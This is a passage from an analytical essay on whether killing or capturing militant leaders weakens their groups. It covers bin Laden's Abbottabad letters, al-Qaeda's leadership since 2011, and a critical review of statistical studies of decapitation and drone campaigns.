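The CIA apparently gained nothing from the vaccination drive, and the children who missed their vaccines had no connection to al-Qaeda. In 2014 the White House said the agency would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover.

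### The letters from Abbottabad

The seized files contain years of letters between bin Laden and his subordinates. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US Military Academy, released seventeen documents in May 2012 with a study called *Letters from Abbottabad*. In 2017 the CIA published about 470,000 files. Nelly Lahoud, who worked on the 2012 study, read almost 6,000 pages of internal letters for her book *The Bin Laden Papers* (2022).

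Lahoud found that bin Laden had been out of touch with his organisation for about three years after the fall of the Taliban. When contact resumed in 2004, an associate wrote to him that al-Qaeda had been weak and aimless in the meantime. Bin Laden replied with plans for new attacks on the scale of September 11, but his subordinates had no means to carry them out.

Even after 2004, contact was slow. Bin Laden wrote on a computer with no internet connection and saved his letters to a small storage device. A courier carried the device to an intermediary, who passed it on towards the tribal areas. If a letter takes a month each way, a leader can complete only six exchanges a year. The trade-off between secrecy and efficiency was severe. Bin Laden could have run the group far more closely by telephone, but he would probably have been found within a few days.

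Bin Laden's letters are full of precautions. In 2010 he told his men to throw away a suitcase that had held ransom money, in case it contained a tracking device. He also wanted members to leave Waziristan, the part of the tribal areas where American drones were killing them, and to travel on cloudy days.

Analysts disagree about how much control bin Laden kept. The West Point study describes him as often exasperated by the regional branches, which killed Muslim civilians and ignored his advice. Writers at Long War Journal replied that the study's seventeen documents were a tiny sample, and that the fuller collection shows him giving orders and receiving reports until the end. The letters contain evidence for both views. In 2010 he refused to let al-Shabaab, the Somali militant group, announce that it had joined al-Qaeda, and it waited until 2012, after his death, to do so. When the Yemeni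 branch proposed making the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki its leader, bin Laden asked for more information about him first. Yet none of his plans for a second September 11 came close to being carried out. Relying on slow letters seems to have left him able to refuse requests but seldom to start operations, because a complicated attack takes dozens of letters to arrange, while a request can be refused in one.

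Al-Qaeda's middle managers could still support an attack abroad while bin Laden was out of reach. The leader of the men who killed 52 people in London in July 2005 had trained with al-Qaeda in Pakistan. Lahoud's view that the group was close to powerless abroad after 2001 therefore goes a little too far, though she has strong evidence that this was true of bin Laden himself.

The files also show that by January 2011 al-Kuwaiti and his brother were exhausted by protecting bin Laden and wanted to stop. Bin Laden had agreed in writing that they would part within months. The Americans did not know this. If Obama had waited until the autumn for better evidence, bin Laden might well have already left the house.

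The published letters contain no good evidence that Pakistani officials sheltered bin Laden, but that doesn't settle the question, because he would have had good reason not to write about such help and American agencies chose what to release. The letters also don't show how much his hiding weakened al-Qaeda, because drone strikes, arrests and the loss of its Afghan camps weakened the group in the same years.

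### Al-Qaeda's core since 2011

Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, became leader about six weeks after the raid. Drone strikes killed two of the men he most needed, Atiyah Abd al-Rahman in August 2011 and Abu Yahya al-Libi in June 2012. Zawahiri's worst setback was a split with al-Qaeda's former branch in Iraq. In 2013 he ordered its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, to keep out of Syria. Baghdadi refused, and the following year the two organisations cut ties and became rivals.

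An American drone killed Zawahiri in Kabul in summer 2022. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that, according to UN experts, many governments considered Saif al-Adel, a former Egyptian officer who had handled bin Laden's security, to be al-Qaeda's uncontested leader. Al-Qaeda had not announced his appointment. The experts, quoted by ThePrint, said this was because the Taliban did not want to acknowledge that Zawahiri had died in Kabul, and because al-Adel was living in Iran, whose Shia government is an awkward host for a Sunni militant.

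In early 2026, al-Adel faced discontent among ordinary members, according to the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026), which described the leadership as "cohesive, though isolated". Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch was increasingly acting as the leader of the wider network. The core still wanted to carry out spectacular attacks abroad, had the Taliban's patronage and trained other groups in Afghanistan.

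The UN team's next report, dated 10 August 2026, found al-Qaeda's senior leadership still marginalised and its ability to attack abroad unclear, according to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*. The network's strength has moved to Africa. Its coalition in the Sahel, JNIM, has 7,000 to 8,000 fighters and in April 2026 attacked Mali's capital and killed the defence minister, according to Reuters' *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda's Mali offensive, UN says*. Most of the $50 million, paid for a hostage seized in Mali, went to JNIM's units, but some reached al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and its core leaders, who are probably in Iran or Afghanistan.

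Bill Roggio and Edmund Fitton-Brown, the UN team's former coordinator, dispute the word "marginalised". In FDD's *UN report* (2026), a podcast from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, they point to the ransom, which they think strengthened the network. The payment is good evidence that the African branches still feel some obligation to the core, but much weaker evidence that the core gives them orders. A leadership that depends partly on its branches' money may find it hard to overrule them. Reuters could not establish how much the core received.

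### What the killing added

By 2011 the pursuit had already taken away most of bin Laden's ability to run al-Qaeda. He could not meet his commanders or supervise an attack, and his hosts wanted him gone. Killing him therefore removed much less capability than killing or capturing him at Tora Bora would have done, because he was still at the centre of the organisation then. According to History News Network's *Senate Report Explores 2001 Escape by bin Laden From Afghan Mountains*, the Senate staff accepted that removing him in 2001 would not have ended the worldwide threat, but they thought his escape had made him a symbol who attracted money and recruits.

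The strongest argument that bin Laden's death mattered is that Zawahiri lacked his authority. Baghdadi, who led the Iraqi branch, would perhaps have obeyed bin Laden. But that branch had often ignored bin Laden too, and if the killing contributed to the split, it also helped produce the Islamic State as an independent group, which for several years was more dangerous than al-Qaeda. One case can't show whether such killings bring retaliation, so that question is left to the statistical studies.

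The raid gave the United States bin Laden's letters, which a bomb would have destroyed, and ended the possibility that he would find a safer refuge and recover some of his control. Many Americans regarded his death as justice for September 11. In June 2011, Obama cited it when he announced that troops would start to leave Afghanistan. The years of pursuit probably did more than the forty-minute raid to reduce al-Qaeda's capacity to attack the United States. This is hard to prove because the pursuit continued after bin Laden died. Drones were still killing the group's managers, and his successors also had to hide.

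## Whether groups end when they lose their leaders

Al-Qaeda still exists more than fifteen years after the Abbottabad raid that killed bin Laden. Its survival alone doesn't show whether his death weakened it, because nobody can know what the group would have become if he had lived. Researchers try to get around this by comparing many groups that lost their leaders with others that didn't. Three such studies, published between 2009 and 2012, appear to contradict each other. One found that groups that had lost a leader were less likely to collapse, and another found that they were several times more likely to. The third found that governments won far more of their wars against insurgents in years when they caught or killed the top leader.

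### Counting collapses

For *When Heads Roll* (2009), Jordan collected 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which a terrorist group lost its top leader, or someone just below him, to death or arrest. According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, she counted an incident as a success if the group was then inactive for two years. By that test, 17 per cent were successes.

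Many groups lost several leaders, so the 298 incidents involved only 96 groups, as the Wilson Quarterly (2010) reported. Jordan gives the results by group in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can Al Qaida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?* Of the groups that had lost a leader, 53 per cent had collapsed. Of those that had never lost one, 70 per cent had. She concluded that decapitation doesn't work and sometimes makes a group more resilient. (The 17 and the 53 per cent are apparently the same collapses counted in two ways, since 17 per cent of 298 incidents and 53 per cent of 96 groups both come to about 51.)

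The same simple count gives the opposite result in Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), which covers 207 groups active in 65 countries at some point between 1970 and 2008.

| Price's groups | Ended | Still active in 2008 | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a top leader | 93 | 38 | 71% |
| Did not | 44 | 32 | 58% |

Part of the difference may come from which groups each counted. Price, then a US Army major, generally left out any group with fewer than four attacks or no deaths, because the public databases are full of groups like the Autonomous Decorators, whose only recorded attack was to throw bags of paint at Germany's interior ministry. Such groups tend to vanish before anyone catches their leaders. If more of them remained in Jordan's data, they would push up her figure of 70 per cent.

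Neither pair of percentages is much use, though, because a group that lasts longer has more time to lose a leader. Suppose there are 200 groups. Half are fragile and break up within a year, and the other half survive all twenty years of a study. The police have a one in ten chance a year of catching each group's leader, and catching him makes no difference to the group.

| Invented groups | Lost a leader | Of these, ended | Never lost a leader | Of these, ended |
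|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fragile | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 durable | 88 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| All 200 | 98 | 10 (10%) | 102 | 90 (88%) |

Arrests have no effect in this example, but anyone who compared the 10 per cent with the 88 per cent would conclude that they keep groups alive.

This bias favours Jordan's result and could explain much of it. She compared groups of similar age, which should reduce the problem. Among groups under twenty years old the gap shrank to 7 per cent, but among those between twenty and thirty it was 20 per cent. The age bands are also so wide that a group that ends in its second year falls in the same band as one that lasts nineteen. Jordan's figures are good evidence that a group usually survives the loss of a leader for at least a couple of years, but poor evidence that the loss helps it survive.

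### Comparing groups of the same age

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a treatment that patients start at different times, and they use survival models to handle it. A survival model takes the groups that still exist at each year of age and tracks which of them end next, rather than measuring the share of all groups that ended. In the invented example, the police catch the leaders of ten fragile and ten durable groups in the first year. Half of those twenty groups end that year, as do half of the other 180, so the model correctly shows no difference between them.

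A survival model can also use groups that were still active when the study stopped. A group that began in 2000 and was still fighting in 2008 counts as lasting at least eight years, so the researcher doesn't have to guess when it will end.

Price used the most common kind, the Cox model. It has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate at which groups end at age t, given that they have survived that long, and h₀(t) is the rate for a baseline group. Each x is a characteristic, such as whether the group has lost its leader (1 if it has, 0 if not), whether it has allies, or how rich its enemy is. The hazard ratio for a characteristic is exp(β). A ratio of 2 means the rate doubles, and a ratio of 1 means it doesn't change. The researcher doesn't have to assume anything about how h₀ changes as groups get older, which is useful because nobody knows how it does.

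Price dated a group's birth from its first attack and treated it as dead once two years had passed without another. He didn't know how long the effect of losing a leader might last, so he tried three versions, in which it lasted for one year, two years, or the rest of the group's life. The hazard ratios ranged from 3.6 to 6.7, where 1 would mean no effect.

If a group of a certain age normally has a 4 per cent chance of ending within a year, a ratio of 3.6 raises the chance to about 14 per cent and a ratio of 6.7 to about 24 per cent, so the group will still probably survive the year. Of the 131 groups that lost a leader, only 40 ended within two years.

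The effect also shrinks as groups get older. When Price allowed for this, the hazard ratio was exp(2.17 − 0.073t), where t is the group's age in years. That is about 8.8 for a new group, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Price says there may be no effect after about twenty years. He presumably means that the estimate is then too uncertain to rule this out, because the formula doesn't reach 1 until a group is about thirty.

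Price reports that religious groups are about 77 per cent less likely to end than nationalist ones, but almost five times as likely to end after losing a leader. These figures are easy to misread, because the second seems to be a multiplier that applies on top of the first. If so, a religious group that has lost its leader ends at about 1.15 times the rate of a nationalist group that has lost one (0.23 × 5), which is hardly a difference. Price's raw counts fit this reading better than they fit a fivefold gap. Seventeen of the 36 religious groups that lost a leader had ended, compared with 23 of the 36 nationalist groups.

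### Leaders of groups that were already failing

A survival model accounts for the effect of time, but it doesn't establish whether losing a leader caused a group to end. A group that is already failing has more deserters and informers and fewer safe houses, so its leader is easier to catch. This is a form of selection bias, which arises when the groups that lose leaders differ from the others in ways that would have affected their survival anyway.

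The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, are an extreme example. Their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, died in May 2009, in the last days of the war, after the army had surrounded what was left of his force. Yearly data show the group losing its leader and ending in the same year, but not that the army had won the war before it reached him.

Selection bias of this kind can produce very large hazard ratios. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 yearly records of groups, 1,000 of them from bad years, when a group is falling apart. In a bad year, half of the groups lose their leader and half end, but losing the leader has no effect on whether a group ends. In an ordinary year, 5 per cent lose their leader and 2 per cent end, again with no connection between the two.

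| Invented records | Lost the leader | Of these, ended | Kept the leader | Of these, ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bad years | 500 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 9,000 ordinary years | 450 | 9 | 8,550 | 171 |
| All 10,000 | 950 | 259 (27%) | 9,050 | 421 (4.7%) |

In this example, groups that lost their leader ended 5.9 times as often as the rest, even though losing a leader had no effect on whether they ended. That ratio is within Price's range. Price may still be right, but a ratio that high isn't enough to prove it.

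To address this problem, Price looked for leaders whose loss had nothing to do with the state of their group. He found a small number, at most sixteen, who had died of illness or in an accident. If groups that lose leaders end sooner only because they were already failing, these deaths should make no difference. When the model assumed that the effect of losing a leader lasts for the rest of the group's life, groups whose leader had died this way were 2.5 times as likely to end. This result was on the edge of statistical significance. If such deaths had no effect, chance would produce a result this large about 7 per cent of the time. Price couldn't run the test for an effect lasting one year, because none of these groups ended in the year its leader died.

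This is some of the best evidence in the article, although it is thin. Price points out that several of these leaders had long illnesses, which gave their groups time to prepare, so a sudden loss might do more damage. The true effect may also be closer to 2.5 than to his main estimates, with selection bias accounting for the difference. There are too few deaths to tell whether either explanation is right.

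Price also found that groups ended nearly as often after other changes of leader. The hazard ratio was 7.2 when the state killed or captured the leader, 5.8 when the group's own members threw him out and 4.7 when he resigned, and these differences could be due to chance. He concludes that a government could hasten a group's end by shaming its leader or encouraging rivals, without killing anyone. A less hopeful reading is that groups change their leaders when things are going badly. Some of the 95 other changes he counted involved leaders who accepted a ceasefire and went into politics, and in those cases the change of leader and the end of the group may be the same event.

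### Hits and misses

Johnston tried to remove selection bias by comparing what follows successful attempts on leaders with what follows failed ones. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken had already used this hit-or-miss comparison to study the assassination of national leaders. A government may choose to attack a leader because it is winning or because it is desperate, but once the attack is under way, whether he dies often depends on luck. During the hunt for Pancho Villa in Mexico, agents working for General Pershing got into his camp and poisoned his coffee. Villa drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. Russian agents once hid explosives in a car that was due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but his plans changed and he travelled with a different driver. If luck decides who survives, the groups whose leaders escaped are a fair guide to what would have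 happened to the other groups if their leaders had lived.

Johnston searched news reports for attempts on the top leaders of 90 insurgencies between 1975 and 2003. He left out plots that came to nothing before anyone fired a shot, planted a bomb or raided a camp. That gave him 118 attempts, of which 46 removed the leader. Apart from some statistical adjustments, the calculation is simple:

effect = (share of wars that ended in years with a hit) − (share that ended in years with only misses)

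The difference was 27 percentage points for the end of the war and 32 points for a government victory. Allowing for chance, the true figures could plausibly be from about 12 to 43 points for the first and about 18 to 46 for the second. Even the low ends of those ranges are large, because in an average year one of these wars had only a 9 per cent chance of ending and a 5 per cent chance of ending in a government victory. The gap between the two estimates is well within the margin of error, but the effect on victory could really be larger if some wars that would have ended in a settlement or a rebel win became government victories instead.

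The results on violence are less solid. With all his adjustments, including one for the previous year's violence, Johnston's estimates imply that deaths and insurgent attacks were both about 80 per cent lower in years with a hit than in years with only misses. Before he adjusted for the region and the type of attack, deaths were about half as high, a difference that could have been chance, and there was no clear difference in the number of attacks. The same adjustments barely changed his estimates for victory. Some of the fall in violence must also come from wars that ended during the year, which left fewer months for attacks. He also took the numbers from a public database, of the kind that missed nearly all of al-Qaeda in Iraq's attacks in 2006.

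### How much of a hit is luck

The design depends on hits and misses being alike except for the result. To check this, Johnston compared how democratic and rich the government was, the country's population, the size of its army, the elevation of the battlefield and its distance from the capital. Only population differed noticeably. But none of these measures how the war was going, which matters most for selection bias.

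The way a government attacks gives some hint of how strong it is. An army that controls the countryside can surround a camp, while one that doesn't may have to rely on a bomb. Raids and sweeps removed the leader 64 per cent of the time, and bombings 29 per cent. Johnston's estimates hardly changed when he compared raids only with other raids and bombings only with other bombings. That is reassuring, but the comparison can't rule out that raids succeed more often against rebels who are already beaten.

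His list of successes includes Prabhakaran and Jonas Savimbi, who led the Angolan rebel movement UNITA. The army killed Savimbi in February 2002 after pursuing his weakened forces for months, and a ceasefire ended the war about six weeks later. Selection bias explains part of that outcome, but probably not all of it, since Savimbi had returned to war after losing an election ten years earlier. Comparing successful and failed attempts can't show how much his death contributed to the war's end and how much UNITA's earlier defeats did.

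The same problem may explain why Johnston found that killing a leader made the war 38 percentage points more likely to end, while capturing one made it only about 3 points more likely, an increase that could easily be chance. This gap is surprising, given how valuable prisoners were to Task Force 714. But leaders tend to die in battle when their forces are collapsing. Perhaps a dead leader also frightens his successors more than an imprisoned one does. Price found no reliable difference between killing and capture.

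Some of the 46 successes also came in the same conflict, so they aren't 46 separate tests. Five removed leaders of one Algerian group, the GIA, which lost the first in 1992 and the fifth in 2002, so it survived at least four of those losses. Seven more removed leaders of Sikh separatist groups in the Indian state of Punjab. Johnston widened his margins of error to allow for repeated attempts within one campaign. But his list names the Sikh groups separately, and if he also treated them as separate campaigns, India's defeat of the Punjab insurgency in the early 1990s could count as several victories.

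### Jordan's objections

Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, called the two newer articles among the most sophisticated work on the subject but criticised both at length. Her best point against Johnston is that failed attempts don't show what happens to groups that are left alone, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to hunt leaders at all. A missed air strike may kill a leader's family and bring him recruits, in which case successful strikes would look effective only by comparison with the harm done by failed ones.

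Johnston anticipated this. He used each country's characteristics to estimate how likely an attempt was in each year of each war, then compared years in which an attempt was about equally likely, including years without one. Compared with years without an attempt, successful attempts raised the chance of the war ending by 28 percentage points and of a government victory by 29. Failed attempts lowered those chances by 3 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. So the benefit seems to come from the successful attempts. Johnston admits that this analysis is more speculative, because he could match years only on the factors he had recorded, which still didn't include how well the war was going.

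Jordan also suggests that groups whose leaders escaped one attack may have lost leaders in others. That is probably true, but it would shrink the measured difference between failed and successful attacks, so Johnston's estimate is, if anything, too low.

Jordan's objection that he counts only top leaders concerns the scope of his result. Losing the top leader may matter more to an insurgency than losing a deputy, and his 27-point figure does not cover the lower-level operatives that most American drone strikes have hit. Her complaint that he studied insurgencies is also about scope. Terrorism databases usually include only groups that attack civilians, a requirement his database lacks, so the two sets of groups only partly overlap. Jordan concedes that she has never seen a satisfying account of how insurgents and terrorists differ.

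The period Johnston covers is a more serious limit. His list includes five leaders removed after 2003, among them Zarqawi, but he writes that his data contain no Islamist insurgencies from after September 2001. He had only ten cases in which an Islamist group lost its leader. Using his estimate to predict what happens to a branch of al-Qaeda or the Islamic State means relying mostly on evidence from communists, separatists and African rebel armies.

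Jordan and Price disagreed mainly about how soon a group must end after losing its leader for the loss to count as the cause. Price thinks Jordan's two-year test is too strict, and compares it to giving up on chemotherapy because the treatment makes patients ill at first. Jordan replies that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else probably ended it. She is right about the version of Price's model in which the effect lasts for the rest of the group's life, but her objection doesn't apply to the versions in which it lasts one or two years, which also gave high ratios. Those shorter versions have a different weakness, because groups already close to collapse are likely to lose their leaders in their last year or two.

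Johnston, Jordan and Price all looked at age, but only Johnston found a larger effect in older conflicts. He estimated the effect at 46 points in wars that had lasted more than ten years and 28 points in shorter ones, but he had only 27 observations from the long wars. Jordan points out that dividing the wars at ten years can't show what happens after twenty. She and Price both found that decapitation does little to groups more than twenty years old.

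### How far apart the results are

Much of the disagreement disappears when studies are compared only on what happened after groups lost their leaders. Price recorded 204 cases in which a state removed a group's top leader, and 40 groups ended within two years of such a loss. That is about 20 per cent of losses, close to Jordan's 17 per cent. Her figure should be slightly lower because she also included leaders below the top.

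| | Jordan | Price | Johnston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses counted | 298, of top and senior leaders | 204, of top leaders | 46, of top leaders |
| What counts as the end | No activity for two years after the loss | No attack for two years, at any later date | The war ends, or the government wins, in the same year |
| How often the end soon followed a loss | 17% | About 20%, within two years | 25 to 30% |
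| Compared with | Groups that never lost a leader | Groups of the same age that hadn't lost one | Wars in which the leader escaped |

Johnston's figure is higher, perhaps because an insurgency can lose a war and still survive as a smaller group. The PKK, for example, largely stopped fighting after Turkey captured Öcalan in 1999 and took up arms again in 2004. A study could count that as the end of the war, the end of the group or a long pause, depending on its definitions and on whether anyone recorded small attacks in between.

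In all three datasets, most groups carried on after losing a leader. In the Texas National Security Review (2021) roundtable on Jordan's 2019 book, Tankel recalls that senior officials under George W. Bush believed killing or capturing terrorist leaders was "the silver bullet against terrorism". Price and Johnston both think the tactic works, but they reject the idea that it is a silver bullet as firmly as Jordan does.

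Researchers still dispute how often the same groups would have ended anyway. Price and Johnston have better methods for answering this than Jordan, whose comparison has a bias that could produce her result by itself. To deal with selection bias, Price looked at leaders' natural deaths, and Johnston compared successful and failed attempts to remove leaders. Both sets of results still suggest that losing the top leader makes a group more likely to end. The true effect is probably smaller than their main estimates, since neither could measure how close a group already was to defeat.

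Despite their disagreement, Price and Jordan reached similar conclusions about bin Laden's death. Writing soon afterwards, both noted that al-Qaeda was more than twenty years old. Jordan expected the killing to do little lasting damage, and Price expected it to do much less than it would have done in the group's early years.

Al-Qaeda in Iraq seemed more likely to collapse when it lost its two top leaders in April 2010, but it took Mosul four years later. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, the New York Times reporter Steven Lee Myers had argued that the killings might work because the group was only seven years old and shrinking. He cited Jordan's finding that small, young groups are the easiest to weaken, and his inference from the statistics was reasonable.

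## What happens to violence after a leader is killed

A group that survives its leader's death may become more or less violent, depending partly on at least four effects. The group may lose skills that only the leader or the men who died with him had. His successor may lose control over subordinates who want more violence than he does. The survivors may retaliate, and the killing may attract recruits.

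Each effect should look different in the records of a group's attacks. Lost skill should produce simpler and perhaps fewer attacks. Loss of control should produce attacks that a leader would have forbidden and may not want to claim. Retaliation should come fairly soon, and the group will probably boast about it. Recruitment should raise violence slowly and for longer.

### Lost skill

The Islamic State seemed to become less skilled after its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, blew himself up during an American raid in October 2019. *The Leader of ISIS is Dead, but Are Targeted Killings Effective?* (Klein 2022) compares 6,802 of the group's attacks in Iraq and Syria under Baghdadi with 62 in the first two months under his successor, using the Global Terrorism Database, a public list compiled from news reports. Suicide bombings made up 10 per cent of the attacks under Baghdadi but only one of the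 62 under his successor. The share of attacks using explosives fell from 66 to 37 per cent, while the share using firearms rose from 12 to 27 per cent.

Baghdadi's death probably didn't cause most of this change. The earlier period starts in 2013 and includes the years when the group ruled cities and ran bomb factories. The group lost its last territory in March 2019, seven months before he died. Klein also found far fewer casualties per attack under the new leader, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when he looked only at 2018 and 2019. The figures for weapons need the same narrower comparison.

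A group may also lose little skill when its top leader dies. *Targeting Quality or Quantity?* (2022) argues that senior leaders delegate operations to lower-ranking ones for security, and Klein reports that the quality of attacks falls most noticeably after a group loses middle-level leaders. Even that decline may be brief. A writer for War on the Rocks points out that companies sometimes replace a manager with a better one, and that a careful group may already be training its next bomb-maker. Lost skill is therefore a better argument for network targeting than for leadership decapitation.

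### Loss of control

Militant leaders often want less violence than their followers, or at least less violence against civilians. They have usually been in the group longer and have seen attacks on civilians reduce public support for it. A young fighter may gain loot or promotion from an attack that harms the group. If a leader's death weakens discipline, the fighter can carry out attacks he already wanted to make.

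In *Explaining Terrorism*, Abrahms and Potter (2015) illustrate this with the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, a Palestinian group. They argue that pressure on its leaders during the uprising that began in 2000 left low-level members free to attack civilians.

Loss of control after a leader's death should increase violence only if the leader had been restraining his followers. If he was more violent than they were, his death should reduce it. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, for example, ignored al-Qaeda's orders to stop beheading people, so he probably wasn't restraining his men much.

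In *Leadership Matters*, Abrahms and Mierau (2017) compared successful and failed attempts to kill leaders, as Johnston had, and found that successful attempts shifted violence from military towards civilian targets. They considered several explanations and favoured the one in which killing leaders empowers lower-level members who are less restrained towards civilians.

Their data for Afghanistan and Pakistan are seriously limited, though, because they had to treat all the groups there as one and stop in 2011, which left them with a single short series. Drone strikes on leaders in Pakistan became more likely to succeed over time. If militants were also attacking more civilians each year for some other reason, the later, successful strikes would appear to have caused the increase.

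Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, avoids this problem by following thirteen groups separately, month by month, from 2004 to 2015. She read reports of 443 American drone strikes in Pakistan and found 137 that reportedly targeted a named leader. An independent project at Stanford University recognised the target as a leader in only 45 of these, which suggests that strike reports tend to overstate the targets' rank. Fifteen of the 45 strikes killed the leader. In the other thirty, he had typically left the house, was only wounded, or turned up alive after being reported dead.

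Like the study of Pakistan's vaccination rates, hers uses difference-in-differences, comparing the change in a group's attacks after a hit with the change after a miss. Attacks were 48 per cent higher in the second month after a hit, 70 per cent higher in the third and 53 per cent higher in the sixth. Groups averaged seven attacks a month after a miss, so the 70 per cent increase means about five extra attacks. The estimates for the other months were also above zero, but small enough to be chance. If hits made no difference, results this unusual across all the months together would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. She found no sign that the groups whose leaders died were already on a different path before the strikes.

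Rigterink thinks loss of control explains the increase best. Unclaimed attacks rose by 55 per cent in the third month and 68 per cent in the sixth, and a leader might well disown attacks he hadn't wanted. Small groups linked to the targeted one were also more likely to carry out their first attack three to five months after a hit, which may mean factions were breaking away.

She reports that attacks on civilians rose, as Abrahms and Mierau would expect, but by her definition 99.8 per cent of all the attacks in her data had a civilian target, so this rise is almost the same as the overall rise. Attacks on military targets also rose, by 70 to 80 per cent in the same three months. Her data therefore show an increase in several kinds of attack, not the shift from soldiers to civilians that Abrahms and Mierau found.

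The increase also depends on what counts as al-Qaeda. Rigterink includes the attacks of its branches abroad. The core and the South Asian branch account for only 44 of the 1,849 attacks, while the branches in Yemen and Iraq account for more than 1,500. When she counted only those 44, the effect disappeared for the whole study. She argues that the branches belong in the count because leaders of several of them spent time in Pakistan and al-Qaeda's core tried to control them. Bin Laden's letters show that he tried, but also that the branches ignored him. If they ignored bin Laden himself, it is hard to see why the death of one of his lieutenants would cause dozens of attacks in Yemen a few months later.

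Most of the effect seems to come from al-Qaeda and the Taliban, the two groups that Rigterink classes as having strong central control. She regards this as support for her theory, because killing a leader cannot weaken discipline that a group never had. But only six of the fifteen hits killed al-Qaeda leaders, and only one killed a Taliban leader. For the other groups, including the Pakistani Taliban, there was no reliable increase in any month, and in the fourth month attacks were about 40 per cent lower. Her study is good evidence that killing a leader does not reliably reduce his group's attacks within six months, but weaker evidence that it increases them, because that result depends heavily on al-Qaeda, an unusual organisation.

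### Life under the drones

A drone campaign can affect a group even in weeks when it kills no leader. *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) examined this in the seven districts, called agencies, that made up most of Pakistan's tribal areas. It recorded militant attacks on civilians and drone strikes in each agency for every week from January 2007 to September 2011, a total of 1,729 observations.

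Drones strike where militants are active, so a simple comparison would make strikes appear to cause attacks. Johnston and Sarbahi therefore compared each of the seven agencies with itself over time, and adjusted for anything that affected all of them in the same week, such as a religious festival. They argue that the exact week of a strike is largely luck, because it depends on cloud cover and on whether an armed drone and an official to approve the strike are available.

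An agency suffered 0.88 attacks a week on average, and about 0.68 in a week with a drone strike. The researchers estimate that a strike also cut the number of people killed or injured from 2.8 a week to 1.7, though they warn that the true drop is probably smaller. Attacks fell more when a strike killed a senior militant. Violence did not increase within 150 kilometres, so the militants don't seem to have just moved to neighbouring areas.

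Johnston and Sarbahi could not show that the drop in violence lasted beyond the week of the strike. A drop that short could also have another explanation. Commanders who gather for a meeting are easy to target, and they are not attacking anyone while they meet, so a quiet week could lead to a strike rather than result from one.

Mir and Moore (2019) report a longer-lasting effect in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, which compares parts of the tribal areas where American drones were allowed to fly with parts where they were not. In the year before the programme began, the affected area had about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month. Mir and Moore estimate that the programme prevented 9 to 13 attacks and 51 to 86 casualties a month. The damage from the strikes could not account for the whole reduction, so they attribute much of it to militants' fear of further strikes.

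Asfandyar Mir describes this fear in *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, which summarizes his research, including interviews with surviving mid-level militants. From 2008 the United States greatly increased its surveillance of the region. Al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban cut back on travel and communication, lost bases, and saw more of their members desert. Leaders and fighters began to suspect each other of spying for the drones. Militants elsewhere also looked for spies in their ranks, at the risk of killing loyal members. According to Klein, the Islamic State executed at least 43 alleged spies between April and June 2016, after a series of American strikes.

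In *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018), Mir argues that a campaign has this effect only if the hunters know the civilian population well enough to pick out militants among it, and act on leads before they are out of date. He told the Irregular Warfare Podcast in 2020 that this knowledge came from intercepted communications, long observation of daily life, and population data, some of it from a local partner. In Pakistan, the CIA had armed drones at nearby bases and substantial secret help from Pakistani intelligence. In Yemen, until 2013, American forces had a weak partner, stricter rules, and no continuous aerial surveillance of the areas they targeted. Mir thinks the campaign there struggled as a result.

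Mir may give the drones too much credit. Pakistan's army also fought the militants on the ground, and he acknowledges that it consolidated the gains. But his account explains how a group can lose much of its ability to act while most of its members are still alive, which a count of dead leaders can't explain.

### Why the results can all be true

Rigterink found more attacks and the other two studies found fewer, but they were comparing different things.

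| Study | What it compares | Where it counts attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Weeks with and without drone strikes | Pakistan's tribal areas | About 0.2 fewer attacks per agency in the week of a strike |
| Mir and Moore | Areas where drones could and could not fly | Pakistan's tribal areas | 9 to 13 fewer attacks a month |
| Rigterink | Strikes that killed a leader and strikes that missed him | Worldwide | 48 to 70 per cent more attacks in three of the next six months |

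The increase in attacks that Rigterink found after a hit came from outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. She found no reliable increase in either country in any month after a hit, and attacks in Pakistan were about 20 per cent lower in the fourth month. Drones overhead made it hard for militants in the tribal areas to meet or move. A branch in Yemen or Iraq faced none of those particular drones, so the only change for it was that a distant superior was dead or out of touch. The precautions that stop a leader from organising attacks nearby also prevent him from forbidding distant branches to attack.

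Even if hits had increased violence in the tribal areas, the drone programme could still have reduced it. If fear of the drones cut attacks from 21 a month to 10, and killing a leader then raised them by half for three months, attacks would reach 15 a month, more than after a miss but fewer than before the programme. Rigterink says her method can't measure the effect of the threat, because the leaders who escaped were living under it too.

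Mahmood and Jetter (2019) studied 420 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016 and concluded that the strikes encouraged terrorism and were responsible for 16 per cent of attacks in the country. Drones fly less in strong wind, so if wind has no other influence on terrorism, any difference between windy and calm periods must come from the strikes. However, wind could also affect militants' own movements, which would bias the result. The finding is harder to reconcile with the other studies, but violence may have fallen in the tribal areas and risen in Pakistani cities several hundred kilometres away, beyond the distance that Johnston and Sarbahi checked. The evidence for a local reduction is fairly good, because two different methods found one, but the effect on the rest of Pakistan is still uncertain.

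### Retaliation and deterrence

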